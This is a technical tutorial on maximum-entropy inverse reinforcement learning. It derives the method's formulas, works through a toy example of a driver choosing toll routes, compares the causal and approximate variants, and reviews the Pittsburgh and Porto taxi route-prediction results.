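# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: how it fits a simple model of a person to demonstrations, and why speech and questions fall outside it

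## Background: inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent, usually a person, wants from a record of what it does. The answer is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or act according to how much the agent values it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced one method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they used it to model the routes that taxi drivers choose in Pittsburgh. The method is still a standard topic in teaching IRL, for example in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026).

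Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem in the form that later work adopted. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the two uses they had in mind for a recovered reward. The reward could be part of a model of how humans and animals learn, and it could give an artificial agent an objective in a particular domain.

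The second use matters because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might award one point for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic beside it, and deduct one point for any action that moves it further away. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add further terms and tune them against each other. Recordings of people merging are much easier to obtain than a good hand-written reward.

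### States, actions and trajectories

Most work on IRL describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the situations the person can be in, and the actions are what the person can do in them. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. A reward function gives the value of each state or action. A discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one; for a short trip it can be left at one, so that all rewards count equally. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

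Ziebart and colleagues built such a process from the road network around Pittsburgh. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a transition from one segment to the next at an intersection. The process has over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. It is deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. The destination is a state in which the trip ends and the driver incurs no further penalties.

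A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish, such as the route a driver takes on one trip. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action if the rule is random. The value of a policy is the total reward a person can expect from following it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner is given a complete MDP and looks for a policy of high value. In the inverse problem, instead of the reward function, it is given demonstrations, which are records of a person's behaviour. It is usually still given the states, actions and transition probabilities, and has to find a reward function that explains the demonstrations.

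A learner could also skip the reward and copy the actions directly. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a robot that sees an expert drive some example routes and then has to cross the city quickly. A robot that has learned to turn right at a certain intersection has no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. If it has learned that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that weren't in the demonstrations.

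### A driver with three routes

A much smaller example than Pittsburgh can show how the method works. A driver regularly travels between the same two places and can take any of three routes with different amounts of toll road. Ten trips went as follows.

| Route | Miles of toll road | Trips out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

Miles of toll road is a feature, a measured property that may matter to the driver. The feature count of a trajectory is its total amount of that property, which is 0 for route A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The average over the ten trips is (6 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 10, or 0.5 toll miles per trip.

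MaxEnt IRL, in its original form, assumes that the reward is linear in the features. Each feature has a reward weight, and the reward of a trajectory τ is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by its weight:

R(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + … + θₖfₖ(τ)

Here f₁(τ) is the count of the first feature along the trajectory, θ₁ is the weight on that feature, and k is the number of features. The whole sum is written θ · f(τ) for short. In the Pittsburgh model, the k = 22 features are the miles driven on each category of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard right.

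With one feature there is one weight, θ. If θ is −1, the three routes have rewards of 0, −1 and −2. If θ is +1, the driver likes toll roads and the routes' ranking reverses. Linearity is restrictive because each toll mile must change the reward by the same amount, and a property missing from the list of features cannot affect the reward.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Suppose the driver had taken route A on all ten trips, and the learner looks for a weight that makes route A the best choice. Weights of −0.1, −1 and −50 all do this, so the demonstrations would determine the weight's sign but not its size.

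A weight of zero also fits. If the driver receives no reward or penalty for anything, all routes are equally good and any choice is optimal. In every MDP, a reward that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits all demonstrations and we learn nothing about the person from it. Ng and Russell called the existence of a large set of rewards that fit the observed policy "degeneracy", and treated it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, because the data do not single out one solution.

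More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. If we give every junction on the map a height and add to each road segment's reward the height gained in driving along it, all routes between the same two places gain the same height overall. Their rewards therefore shift by the same amount, and the driver has no reason to choose differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states more generally that, in a model where people choose with some randomness, even complete knowledge of a person's policy identifies the reward only up to an addition of this type. According to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a whole set of rewards remains possible whether the learner assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator or uses either of two common models of imperfect choice. The reward is also ambiguous when features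 always vary together in the demonstrations, as toll miles and speed do on a network where only the toll roads are fast.

The driver in the table poses a different problem. Any negative weight makes A the only optimal route, and any positive weight makes C the only one, so only a weight of zero makes all ten trips optimal. A learner that requires every trip to be optimal can therefore return only zero, which is useless. Yet the record does contain information, because the driver took A, the toll-free route, twice as often as B and six times as often as C.

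Because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, early methods added a preference among them. Ng and Russell chose rewards under which the observed policy beats its alternatives as clearly as possible. Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006, also looks for a reward that separates the demonstrated behaviour from the alternatives, and it requires a larger margin over those that differ more from the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues objected that this approach has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else. They thought this was common, since people are imperfect and a model often captures only part of what they respond to. Gammelli and colleagues are more favourable. They point out that the method allows violations of the margin at a penalty, so it can still return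 an informative reward from imperfect demonstrations.

### Matching feature counts

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) changed the learner's goal from finding the person's true reward to finding a policy whose expected feature counts equal those of the demonstrations. For the driver, any way of choosing routes that averages 0.5 toll miles per trip meets this goal.

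The expected reward of a policy is the average of θ · f(τ) over the trajectories it produces. Because the reward is linear in the features, this average equals the dot product of θ and the expected feature counts. Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore have the same expected reward, whatever θ is. So a learner that matches the person's expected feature counts performs as well as the person under the person's own θ, even if it doesn't know θ.

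An approximate match in feature counts gives approximately equal performance. In the version from a McGill University lecture (2024), if no weight is larger than 1 in size and the gaps between the two sets of feature counts add up to at most ε, the expected rewards differ by at most ε. If a learner differs from the driver only in averaging 0.52 toll miles instead of 0.5, their expected rewards differ by at most 0.02 per trip.

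Ziebart and colleagues describe matching as both necessary and sufficient for equal performance. In the example, the averages are 0.52 and 0.5, so the expected rewards differ by 0.02 × θ, which is zero only if θ is zero. A learner that does not know θ can therefore be sure of equal performance only if it makes the averages equal.

This guarantee has two limits. First, it promises only that the learner will do as well as the driver, not better. If the driver's one trip on route C was a mistake, a learner that matches the average loses as much reward to the mistake as the driver did. Second, the guarantee depends on the reward being linear in the listed features. If route C also passes a school that the driver prefers to avoid at certain hours, but the features record only tolls, two policies with the same average toll could differ a good deal in how well they serve the driver.

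Many policies match the driver's average of 0.5 toll miles. The driver takes A, B and C in proportions of 6, 3 and 1, but a learner would get the same average by taking A and B equally often and never C, or by taking A three times in four, C once in four and never B. In general, if the learner takes C with probability c, it must take B with probability 0.5 − 2c and A with probability 0.5 + c to match the average, and c can be any number from 0 to 0.25.

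Feature matching therefore replaces the problem of many rewards fitting one policy with the problem of many policies fitting the same feature counts. Abbeel and Ng's method returns a policy that matches, or a mixture of policies if no single one does, but Ziebart and colleagues noted that it gives no principle for choosing among the matching candidates. This choice affects prediction. A learner that settled on A and C would treat route B as impossible, although the driver took it on three trips out of ten. The learner would still match the figure of 0.5 despite this error.

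### Entropy

The principle that Ziebart and colleagues used to make the choice rests on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome of a random event is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an outcome with probability zero contributes nothing. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33, since a person who always guesses heads will usually be right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a fixed number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, and it falls as the probability gathers on a few.

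The maximum entropy principle, which dates from work by Jaynes in 1957, is a way to choose a probability distribution when only some of its averages are known. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that infinitely many distributions typically have the required averages, so choosing one requires a further condition. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy. Any other choice would favour some outcomes more strongly than the known averages require, with no evidence for doing so.

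Among the driver's candidates, the half-and-half split between A and B has an entropy of 0.69, the split between A and C has 0.56, and the recorded proportions have 0.90. An even split over all three routes has 1.10, the maximum for three outcomes, but it averages one toll mile per trip, which doesn't match the driver's average.

Given a record like this one, MaxEnt IRL finds the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated feature counts. The reward weights define that distribution. The driver could also say "I avoid toll roads when I can", but the fitted model has no place for such a sentence. The question is why, and what a model would need in order to learn from it.

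## The probability distribution over trajectories

In the highest-entropy distribution that matches a set of feature counts, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The calculation finds the reward weights that make the distribution match those counts.

### From matching to the exponential form

Write p(τ) for the probability that the learner gives to trajectory τ, and f̃ for the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The learner looks for the p that makes the entropy

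H(p) = −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ)

as large as possible while meeting two conditions:

Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1

The symbol Σ means a sum over every possible trajectory. The first condition requires the expected feature counts to equal the demonstrated ones, and the second requires the probabilities to add to one.

The standard tool for such a problem is the method of Lagrange multipliers. The learner multiplies each condition by an unknown number, its multiplier, and adds the products to the entropy. It can then look for the maximum as if there were no conditions, and choose the multipliers afterwards so that the conditions hold. With a multiplier θ for each feature and a multiplier λ for the total probability, the quantity to maximise is

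L = −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ) + θ · (Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ (Σ p(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

−ln p(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0

Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) × exp(λ − 1)

The second factor is the same for all trajectories. Since the probabilities add to one, it must equal 1/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(θ · f(τ)) over all trajectories. The result is

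P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z

Z, the partition function, sums over every trajectory the model allows, including those the person never took. Exponentials are positive, so no probability is negative. Entropy is strictly concave and the conditions are linear, so there is only one maximum.

The weights θ entered as multipliers, and neither condition includes a reward, so reading θ · f(τ) as the reward of a trajectory is an interpretation. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it "(somewhat) justified" because the equations for computing the distribution closely resemble those for planning with a known reward.

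On that reading, the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities depends only on the difference in their rewards. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.72) times as likely. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and Z by the same factor.

Z can also be infinite if trips have no maximum length. Suppose a driver can continue in two ways at every junction and each road segment has a reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ paths of n segments, each contributing exp(−0.5n), so their combined contribution grows with n. Z is finite only if the reward per segment is below −ln 2, or about −0.69. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that Z may diverge even when all rewards are negative. They added that if the demonstrated trips all end after finitely many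 steps, the weights that maximise entropy must give a finite Z.

### The three routes solved

The driver's record averages 0.5 toll miles per trip, and there is one weight to find. Let x = exp(θ), the factor by which one more toll mile multiplies a route's probability. Routes A, B and C then have probabilities in the proportions 1, x and x², and the matching condition is

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 0.5

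This simplifies to 3x² + x − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is x = 0.434. The weight is θ = ln 0.434 = −0.834, and Z is 1.623.

| Route | Toll miles | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability | Share of recorded trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.616 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | −0.834 | 0.434 | 0.268 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | −1.668 | 0.189 | 0.116 | 0.1 |

The entropy of this distribution is 0.901 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). This is well above the entropies of the two earlier splits, 0.693 and 0.562, and just above that of the recorded proportions, 0.898.

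The fitted probabilities differ slightly from the record because a single weight makes B 0.434 times as likely as A, and C 0.434 times as likely as B. In the record, these ratios are a half and a third. MaxEnt IRL matches only the average, and ten trips are too few to tell whether the difference is due to chance.

The solution also removes two of the difficulties with optimal behaviour. A weight of zero no longer fits, because it would make the routes equally likely and give an average of one toll mile. The size of the weight now matters as well as its sign. A weight of −0.1 gives an average of 0.93 toll miles, and a weight of −50 gives practically none. No finite weight yet fits a driver who always takes route A, because an average of exactly zero requires B and C to have zero probability.

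### What the maximum entropy principle justifies

The exponential formula is much older than IRL. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), a set of notes, traces it to equilibrium statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the properties of matter by the statistics of its particles. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), Jaynes showed that the field's usual rules, starting with the partition function, follow from a principle of inference. He described the maximum-entropy distribution as "the least biased estimate possible on the given information".

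SFI Press' *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* explains that, on this view, a person who knows nothing about the outcomes should give them equal probabilities. A learner with no record of the driver would therefore give each of the three routes a probability of one third. The only reason to depart from these equal probabilities is the average of 0.5 toll miles.

A second justification concerns prediction. Suppose we score the learner by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the route the driver then took. An adversary chooses how often the driver takes each route, as long as the average is 0.5 toll miles. Gleave and Toyer explain that the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected loss against such an adversary. In the example, its expected loss is 0.901 whatever the adversary does. If the learner predicted the recorded proportions instead,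 an adversary who used only A and C could raise the expected loss to 0.959. If it predicted an even split between A and B, any use of C would make the expected loss infinite.

Both arguments are about what a learner should conclude from limited information. They give no evidence that people behave this way. A driver who is late one day in four, and takes C on those days and A on the rest, also averages 0.5 toll miles. The learner would expect this driver to take B on 27% of trips, but the driver never takes B. The learner could do better with a feature that records lateness, but the principle does not determine which features to include. Whether people choose with exponential probabilities is an empirical question. A separate line of work derives the same formula as a theory of choice.

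### Whole trajectories and single actions

A driver can choose a route one junction at a time, so a learner could assign a probability to each action and multiply these probabilities along the route. Ziebart and colleagues compared MaxEnt IRL with a model of this kind, which Ramachandran and Amir, and Neu and Szepesvári, had used in 2007. In that model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*), where Q* is the reward for taking the action and then following the best course to the end.

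Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference between the action-based model and MaxEnt IRL with three equally good paths between two places. At the first junction, one turn leads onto path 3 and the other leads to a second junction, where paths 1 and 2 separate. In the action-based model, both turns at each junction have the same Q*, so each has a probability of 50%. Path 3 therefore gets 50%, and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. MaxEnt IRL gives each path one third. They added that the action-based figures would differ on the return trip, when the driver meets the junctions from the other end.

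The cause is called label bias, a term from the literature on models that label sequences. The action-based model makes the probabilities at each junction add to one, so it compares a path only with the others still available there. Probability is divided again at every branch, which leaves more for paths that branch rarely. This can make a worse path the most likely one. If paths 1 and 2 have a reward of 0 and path 3 has −0.5, the action-based model gives a probability of 38% to path 3 and 31% to each of the others. MaxEnt IRL gives 23% to path 3 and 38% to each of the others.

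MaxEnt IRL can still predict the driver's turn at a junction. The probability of a turn is the share of the total exponentiated reward, over all paths continuing from the junction, that belongs to paths beginning with that turn. At the start, all three paths have equal reward, and two begin with one turn and one with the other, so the turns have probabilities of two thirds and one third. The action-based model gets this example wrong because it values a turn only by its best continuation, regardless of how many good ones there are.

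Counting whole trajectories also has a drawback, because the result depends on what the learner counts as a separate trajectory. Suppose route A has two toll-free variants that differ by one side street. The same average of 0.5 toll miles now gives a weight of −0.405 instead of −0.834. Equal thirds are a sensible prediction for three distinct paths, but if paths 1 and 2 are nearly the same road, the split of 50, 25 and 25 may describe the driver better.

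### When outcomes are random

On the Pittsburgh road network, a turn always leads to the road shown on the map. When actions have uncertain results, a trajectory depends on chance as well as choice, so the formula has to separate the two.

Suppose the driver can take a main road with a reward of −1.5, or a shortcut over a lifting bridge. The shortcut has a reward of 0 if the bridge is down and −4 if it is up. The two are equally likely, and the driver finds out which it is only after taking the shortcut. The shortcut's expected reward is −2, so the main road is better on average.

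Ziebart and colleagues approached such problems in 2008 by treating every random outcome as if it were fixed in advance. The process is then deterministic, so the exponential formula applies, and the learner averages the resulting probabilities over the possible outcomes. The formula gives the shortcut a probability of 82% with the bridge down and 8% with the bridge up, for an average of 45%. This calculation lets the driver's choice depend on the position of the bridge, which the driver cannot know at that point.

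The exact average is generally too expensive to compute for larger problems. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for all outcomes. This leads to a simpler formula, which multiplies the exponential by the probability of each transition along the trajectory:

P(τ) ≈ exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z × (product of the transition probabilities along τ)

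The main road now contributes exp(−1.5), or 0.223. The shortcut contributes 0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−4), or 0.509. The driver therefore takes the shortcut with probability 0.509 / (0.509 + 0.223), or 70%. The assumption about Z fails badly here, because Z is 1.22 with the bridge down and 0.24 with it up.

Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential, where the logarithm of each probability acts as an additional reward. The lucky trip has a reward of 0 and a probability of one half. Since ln 0.5 is −0.69, the formula treats it as a trip with a reward of −0.69, which is still higher than the reward for the main road. The formula works as if the driver could choose good luck in exchange for a fixed reduction in reward. It implies that the bridge is down on 98% of the trips over the shortcut, when the true figure is 50%.

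Making the bad outcome worse barely lowers the probability of the shortcut, which the formula would still put at 69% even if the reward with the bridge up were minus one million. A learner using this formula could not explain a driver's caution by a dislike of delays at the bridge, however strong.

In a follow-up paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues called their earlier treatment of random outcomes approximate and proposed a replacement. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also considered the original argument heuristic, but they found a rigorous derivation of the resulting formula. Among the distributions that match the feature counts, the formula gives the one closest to the transition probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far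 one distribution is from another. Even this closest distribution can still shift the odds of the bridge in the driver's favour.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, changed the quantity that the learner maximises. They objected that the usual approach treats future states as known in advance, although a future state cannot influence an earlier action. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty of each action given only what the person knows when taking it. In a Markov decision process it is

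H = E[−Σ ln P(aₜ | sₜ)]

where aₜ and sₜ are the action and state at step t, the sum runs over the steps of a trip, and E is the average over trips.

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. A driver who always takes the shortcut has a causal entropy of zero, because the choice is certain. The trajectory entropy is 0.69, all of it from the bridge. A learner that maximises trajectory entropy therefore favours options with unpredictable results, whether or not the demonstrations support this.

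Maximising causal entropy, with the feature counts matched and the transition probabilities held at their true values, again leads through Lagrange multipliers to an exponential form. The form now applies to each action, through three equations:

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first equation sums over the possible next states s′, and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward of the action plus the average value of the state it leads to. The second sums over the available actions, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. The third gives the probability of each action. The learner computes Q and V backwards from the end of the trip, where V is zero.

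The first two are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equations, which a planner uses to find the best policy, V(s) is the largest Q value. The soft equations replace this maximum with the logarithm of summed exponentials, which is somewhat higher than the largest Q value and rises when there are more good actions to choose from. V(s) then equals the reward the person can expect plus the entropy of the choices still to come.

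For the shortcut, Q is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−4), or −2. For the main road, it is −1.5. V is then ln(exp(−2) + exp(−1.5)), or −1.03. The driver takes the shortcut, which is the worse option, with probability exp(−2 + 1.03), or 38%.

The causal version differs from the 2008 approximation in one step, where it averages the possible rewards themselves and values the shortcut at −2. The approximation averages the exponentials of those rewards and then takes the logarithm, which gives −0.68. A very bad outcome adds almost nothing to an average of exponentials, but it counts in full in an average of rewards. If the reward with the bridge up were minus one million, the causal version would give the shortcut a probability of practically zero.

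Ziebart and colleagues also extended the log-loss guarantee to this setting. When states become known one at a time, the causal distribution minimises the worst-case loss, which they say is not true of the other kinds of entropy. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover. They made five demonstration flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. A controller using the reward learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. One trained by maximum margin planning did poorly, because no reward made the imperfect flights optimal. The experiment supports the claim that the method tolerates mistakes, but it did not include the 2008 approximation, and the demonstrator was a program.

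In 2022, Gleave and Toyer described the causal version as the most popular formulation of IRL. It is still used, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies it to models of large populations of interacting agents.

The two versions are identical when outcomes are certain, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes. Each action then leads to a single next state, so Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the value of that state. When we multiply the action probabilities along a trajectory, the values of the intermediate states cancel. The product is the exponential of the total reward divided by exp(V) at the starting state, and this exp(V) equals Z. For the driver's three routes, V at the start is ln 1.623, or 0.484, and both versions give a weight of −0.834.

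## Fitting the reward weights to demonstrations

Solving a quadratic equation gave the weight for the three routes. The Pittsburgh model has 22 features and too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues search numerically for the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. These are also the weights that match the feature counts.

### Matching features and maximising likelihood

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations. The probabilities of separate trips multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. Since ln P(τ) equals θ · f(τ) − ln Z, the average log-likelihood per demonstration is

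L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ)

where f̃ is again the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The first term rises when the weights give more reward to the demonstrated trips. The second term falls when they give more reward to any trip, whether or not the driver took it.

To find the maximum, the learner uses the gradient of L, which is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. The slope of ln Z is

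(1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) = Σ P(τ) f(τ)

which is the model's expected feature counts. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the two agree, so the weights of maximum likelihood are the multipliers from the entropy calculation.

The learner also uses the gradient to search for the weight. It lowers the weight on toll miles if the model predicts more of them than the driver drove, and raises it if the model predicts fewer. The search for the driver's weight goes as follows, starting from zero and adding the whole gradient at each step (a step size of 1).

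| Step | θ | Expected toll miles | Gradient | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.000 | −0.500 | −1.099 |
| 1 | −0.500 | 0.680 | −0.180 | −0.930 |
| 2 | −0.680 | 0.578 | −0.078 | −0.907 |
| 3 | −0.758 | 0.538 | −0.038 | −0.903 |
| Limit | −0.834 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.901 |

Each step roughly halves the remaining distance to −0.834. With a step size of 5, the weight would instead jump to −2.5, then back to −0.44, and keep overshooting.

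The search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global, because L is concave. Its second derivative is minus the variance of the feature count, so it is never positive. Ziebart and colleagues state this property for deterministic problems. They contrast it with the action-based models, where the objective may have several local optima and the search can end at a poor one.

Ten trips give only an estimate of the driver's long-run average, and matching an estimate exactly can go wrong. In the extreme case, the driver took route A on all ten trips. The gradient is then negative at every weight, so the search keeps lowering the weight forever.

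One remedy is to let the expected count differ from the recorded one by a margin. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that this is equivalent to subtracting from L a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each weight. With a margin of 0.1 toll miles, the weight for the original record is −0.640 instead of −0.834. For the driver who always takes A, the weight is now finite, at −2.38. However, this second weight depends heavily on the margin, which the designer has to choose.

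Adding features also means estimating more averages, but according to Ziebart and colleagues, the bound on the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

### Expected counts without a list of routes

Every step of the search requires the model's expected feature counts. With three routes, the learner can list them all and average their feature counts. Listing every route on a real map is infeasible because the number of routes multiplies at every junction. A trip with 50 junctions and two ways to continue at each has about 10¹⁵ possible routes.

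But many of these routes share most of their roads, which lets Ziebart and colleagues avoid repeating calculations. Their algorithm works backwards from the destination, then forwards from the start.

Suppose the toll road in the example has an exit after one mile. At the start, the driver either takes the free road all the way (route A) or enters the toll road. At the exit, the driver either leaves (route B) or drives a second toll mile (route C). The weight is −0.834, so each toll mile multiplies a route's contribution by 0.434.

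1. **Backward pass.** For each place, the learner computes Z, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways of getting from there to the destination. At the destination, Z is 1. At the exit, leaving contributes 1 and staying contributes 0.434, so Z is 1.434. At the start, the free road contributes 1 and the toll road contributes 0.434 × 1.434, or 0.623, so Z is 1.623. This is the same partition function as before.
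2. **Local action probabilities.** The probability of each action is its share of the total at that place. The driver enters the toll road with probability 0.623 / 1.623, or 38.4%. At the exit, the driver stays on it with probability 0.434 / 1.434, or 30.3%.
3. **Forward pass.** The learner starts with one trip and divides it among the roads according to these probabilities. The first toll mile receives 0.384 trips and the second receives 0.384 × 0.303, or 0.116.

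The expected toll mileage is 0.384 + 0.116 = 0.5. The learner did not have to list the routes, because the figure of 1.434 at the exit accounts for everything that can happen after the exit.

Real road networks contain loops, so a single backward pass is not enough. The learner repeats the calculation for a large fixed number of rounds, and each round adds paths one segment longer. For Pittsburgh, a round needs one small calculation for each of the map's 900,000 transitions, so 500 rounds need only 450 million. The learner has to repeat the whole procedure whenever the weights change, and separately for each destination.

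*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives a more symmetrical version of the algorithm for the same taxi data. Its forward pass sums the exponentiated rewards of all ways of reaching a road from the start. The road's expected use is this sum times the road's own exponentiated reward times the Z at its far end, divided by the Z at the start. For the second toll mile, this gives 0.434 × 0.434 × 1 / 1.623, which is again 0.116.

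### An error in the published algorithm

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed the 2008 algorithm and its 2010 revision, and found that both can compute the wrong counts when actions have random results. Ziebart confirmed to them that the algorithms are approximate. Most online implementations had followed the published versions, so they had the same fault.

The proof uses an artificial case in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and the starting state is also random. The forward pass then predicts equal numbers of visits to all states whatever the reward weights are, so the gradient does not depend on the weights either. Under the exponential formula, however, trajectories through high-reward states are more probable, so those states should have more visits.

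The two calculations give different results for the shortcut over the lifting bridge. The 2008 formula gives a probability of about 1% to a trip on which the driver takes the shortcut and finds the bridge up, because it treats good luck as something the driver can partly choose. The backward pass uses this formula and gives a 70% chance that the driver takes the shortcut. The forward pass then applies the true odds for the bridge and predicts that 35% of all trips will meet a raised bridge. The learner is therefore comparing the demonstrations with counts from a different distribution than the one it is fitting.

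Snoswell and colleagues corrected this by including the transition probabilities in both passes. For each state and time step, they multiply the total over all ways of getting there by the total over all ways of continuing, then divide by Z. They also allowed demonstrations of different lengths. At first this made the running time grow with the square of the longest length, because each length needed its own backward pass. They avoided the extra passes with a "padding trick", which adds an artificial state that a finished trip can enter and stay in without any reward, so that all trips have the same length. On a grid of 64 squares, this made the program about 100 times faster.

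They tested the exact algorithm on FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a slippery grid of 16 squares. Each algorithm learned a reward from 50 demonstrations. They then measured how much true reward, summed over all starting squares, an agent would lose if it planned with the learned reward instead of the true one. The loss averaged 55 with the exact algorithm, 634 with the 2008 algorithm and 597 with the 2010 one.

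This supports the correction, but the exact algorithm gives exact results only for the 2008 formula, which still treats chance outcomes as if the person chose them. The causal version of MaxEnt IRL keeps the transition probabilities at their true values, so a forward pass that uses those values is correct for that version.

Snoswell and colleagues also fitted the model to taxi trips in Porto, on a map of 292,604 road segments. They trained it on 13,551 trips and tested it on 5,808. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than the rule of always taking the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights each matched only about a tenth as much of the route distance as either of these.

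The proof does not explain this failure, because each turn on the Porto map always leads to the same place. One possible cause is that the published algorithm starts with a value of 1 at every state, which lets paths end anywhere. This is consistent with the 2010 revision, which changed how the algorithm handles the ends of trips. The Porto result is also somewhat at odds with the original study in Pittsburgh, where the fitted model did well.

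### The Pittsburgh taxi study

For the original study, 25 taxi drivers carried GPS devices for twelve weeks. Ziebart and colleagues recorded over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the positions to the road map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. They then discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on one fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403 trips.

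The learner fitted one set of weights for all 25 drivers, using the 22 feature counts. To save time, it compared each recorded trip with a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of every possible path. In the test, each model predicted the route of a trip from its start and destination.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
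| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that MaxEnt IRL was significantly better on every measure. It beat fastest-time routing by more than six percentage points, but the next-best method by only about one. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, and the choice of probability model added a little.

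The two rows for the action-based model use the same weights. The first takes the model's most probable route, and the second takes the route with the lowest total cost. The second does slightly better, as expected if label bias distorts the model's probabilities.

The last column measures how much probability a model gave to the routes drivers took. A difference of 1.06 in the logarithm means MaxEnt IRL made a typical route about 2.9 times as probable as the action-based model did. Some of this advantage may come from the restricted class of paths. If the evaluation used the same class, MaxEnt IRL had fewer alternatives to spread its probability over. The first two columns do not have this problem, because they depend only on the single route each model predicts.

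The learned weights are easy to read when expressed as time. Ziebart and colleagues scaled them so that a mile of interstate counts as the time it takes to drive at 65 miles per hour. On this scale, each additional road segment of any type adds 1.4 seconds, so the model penalises routes made up of many short roads.

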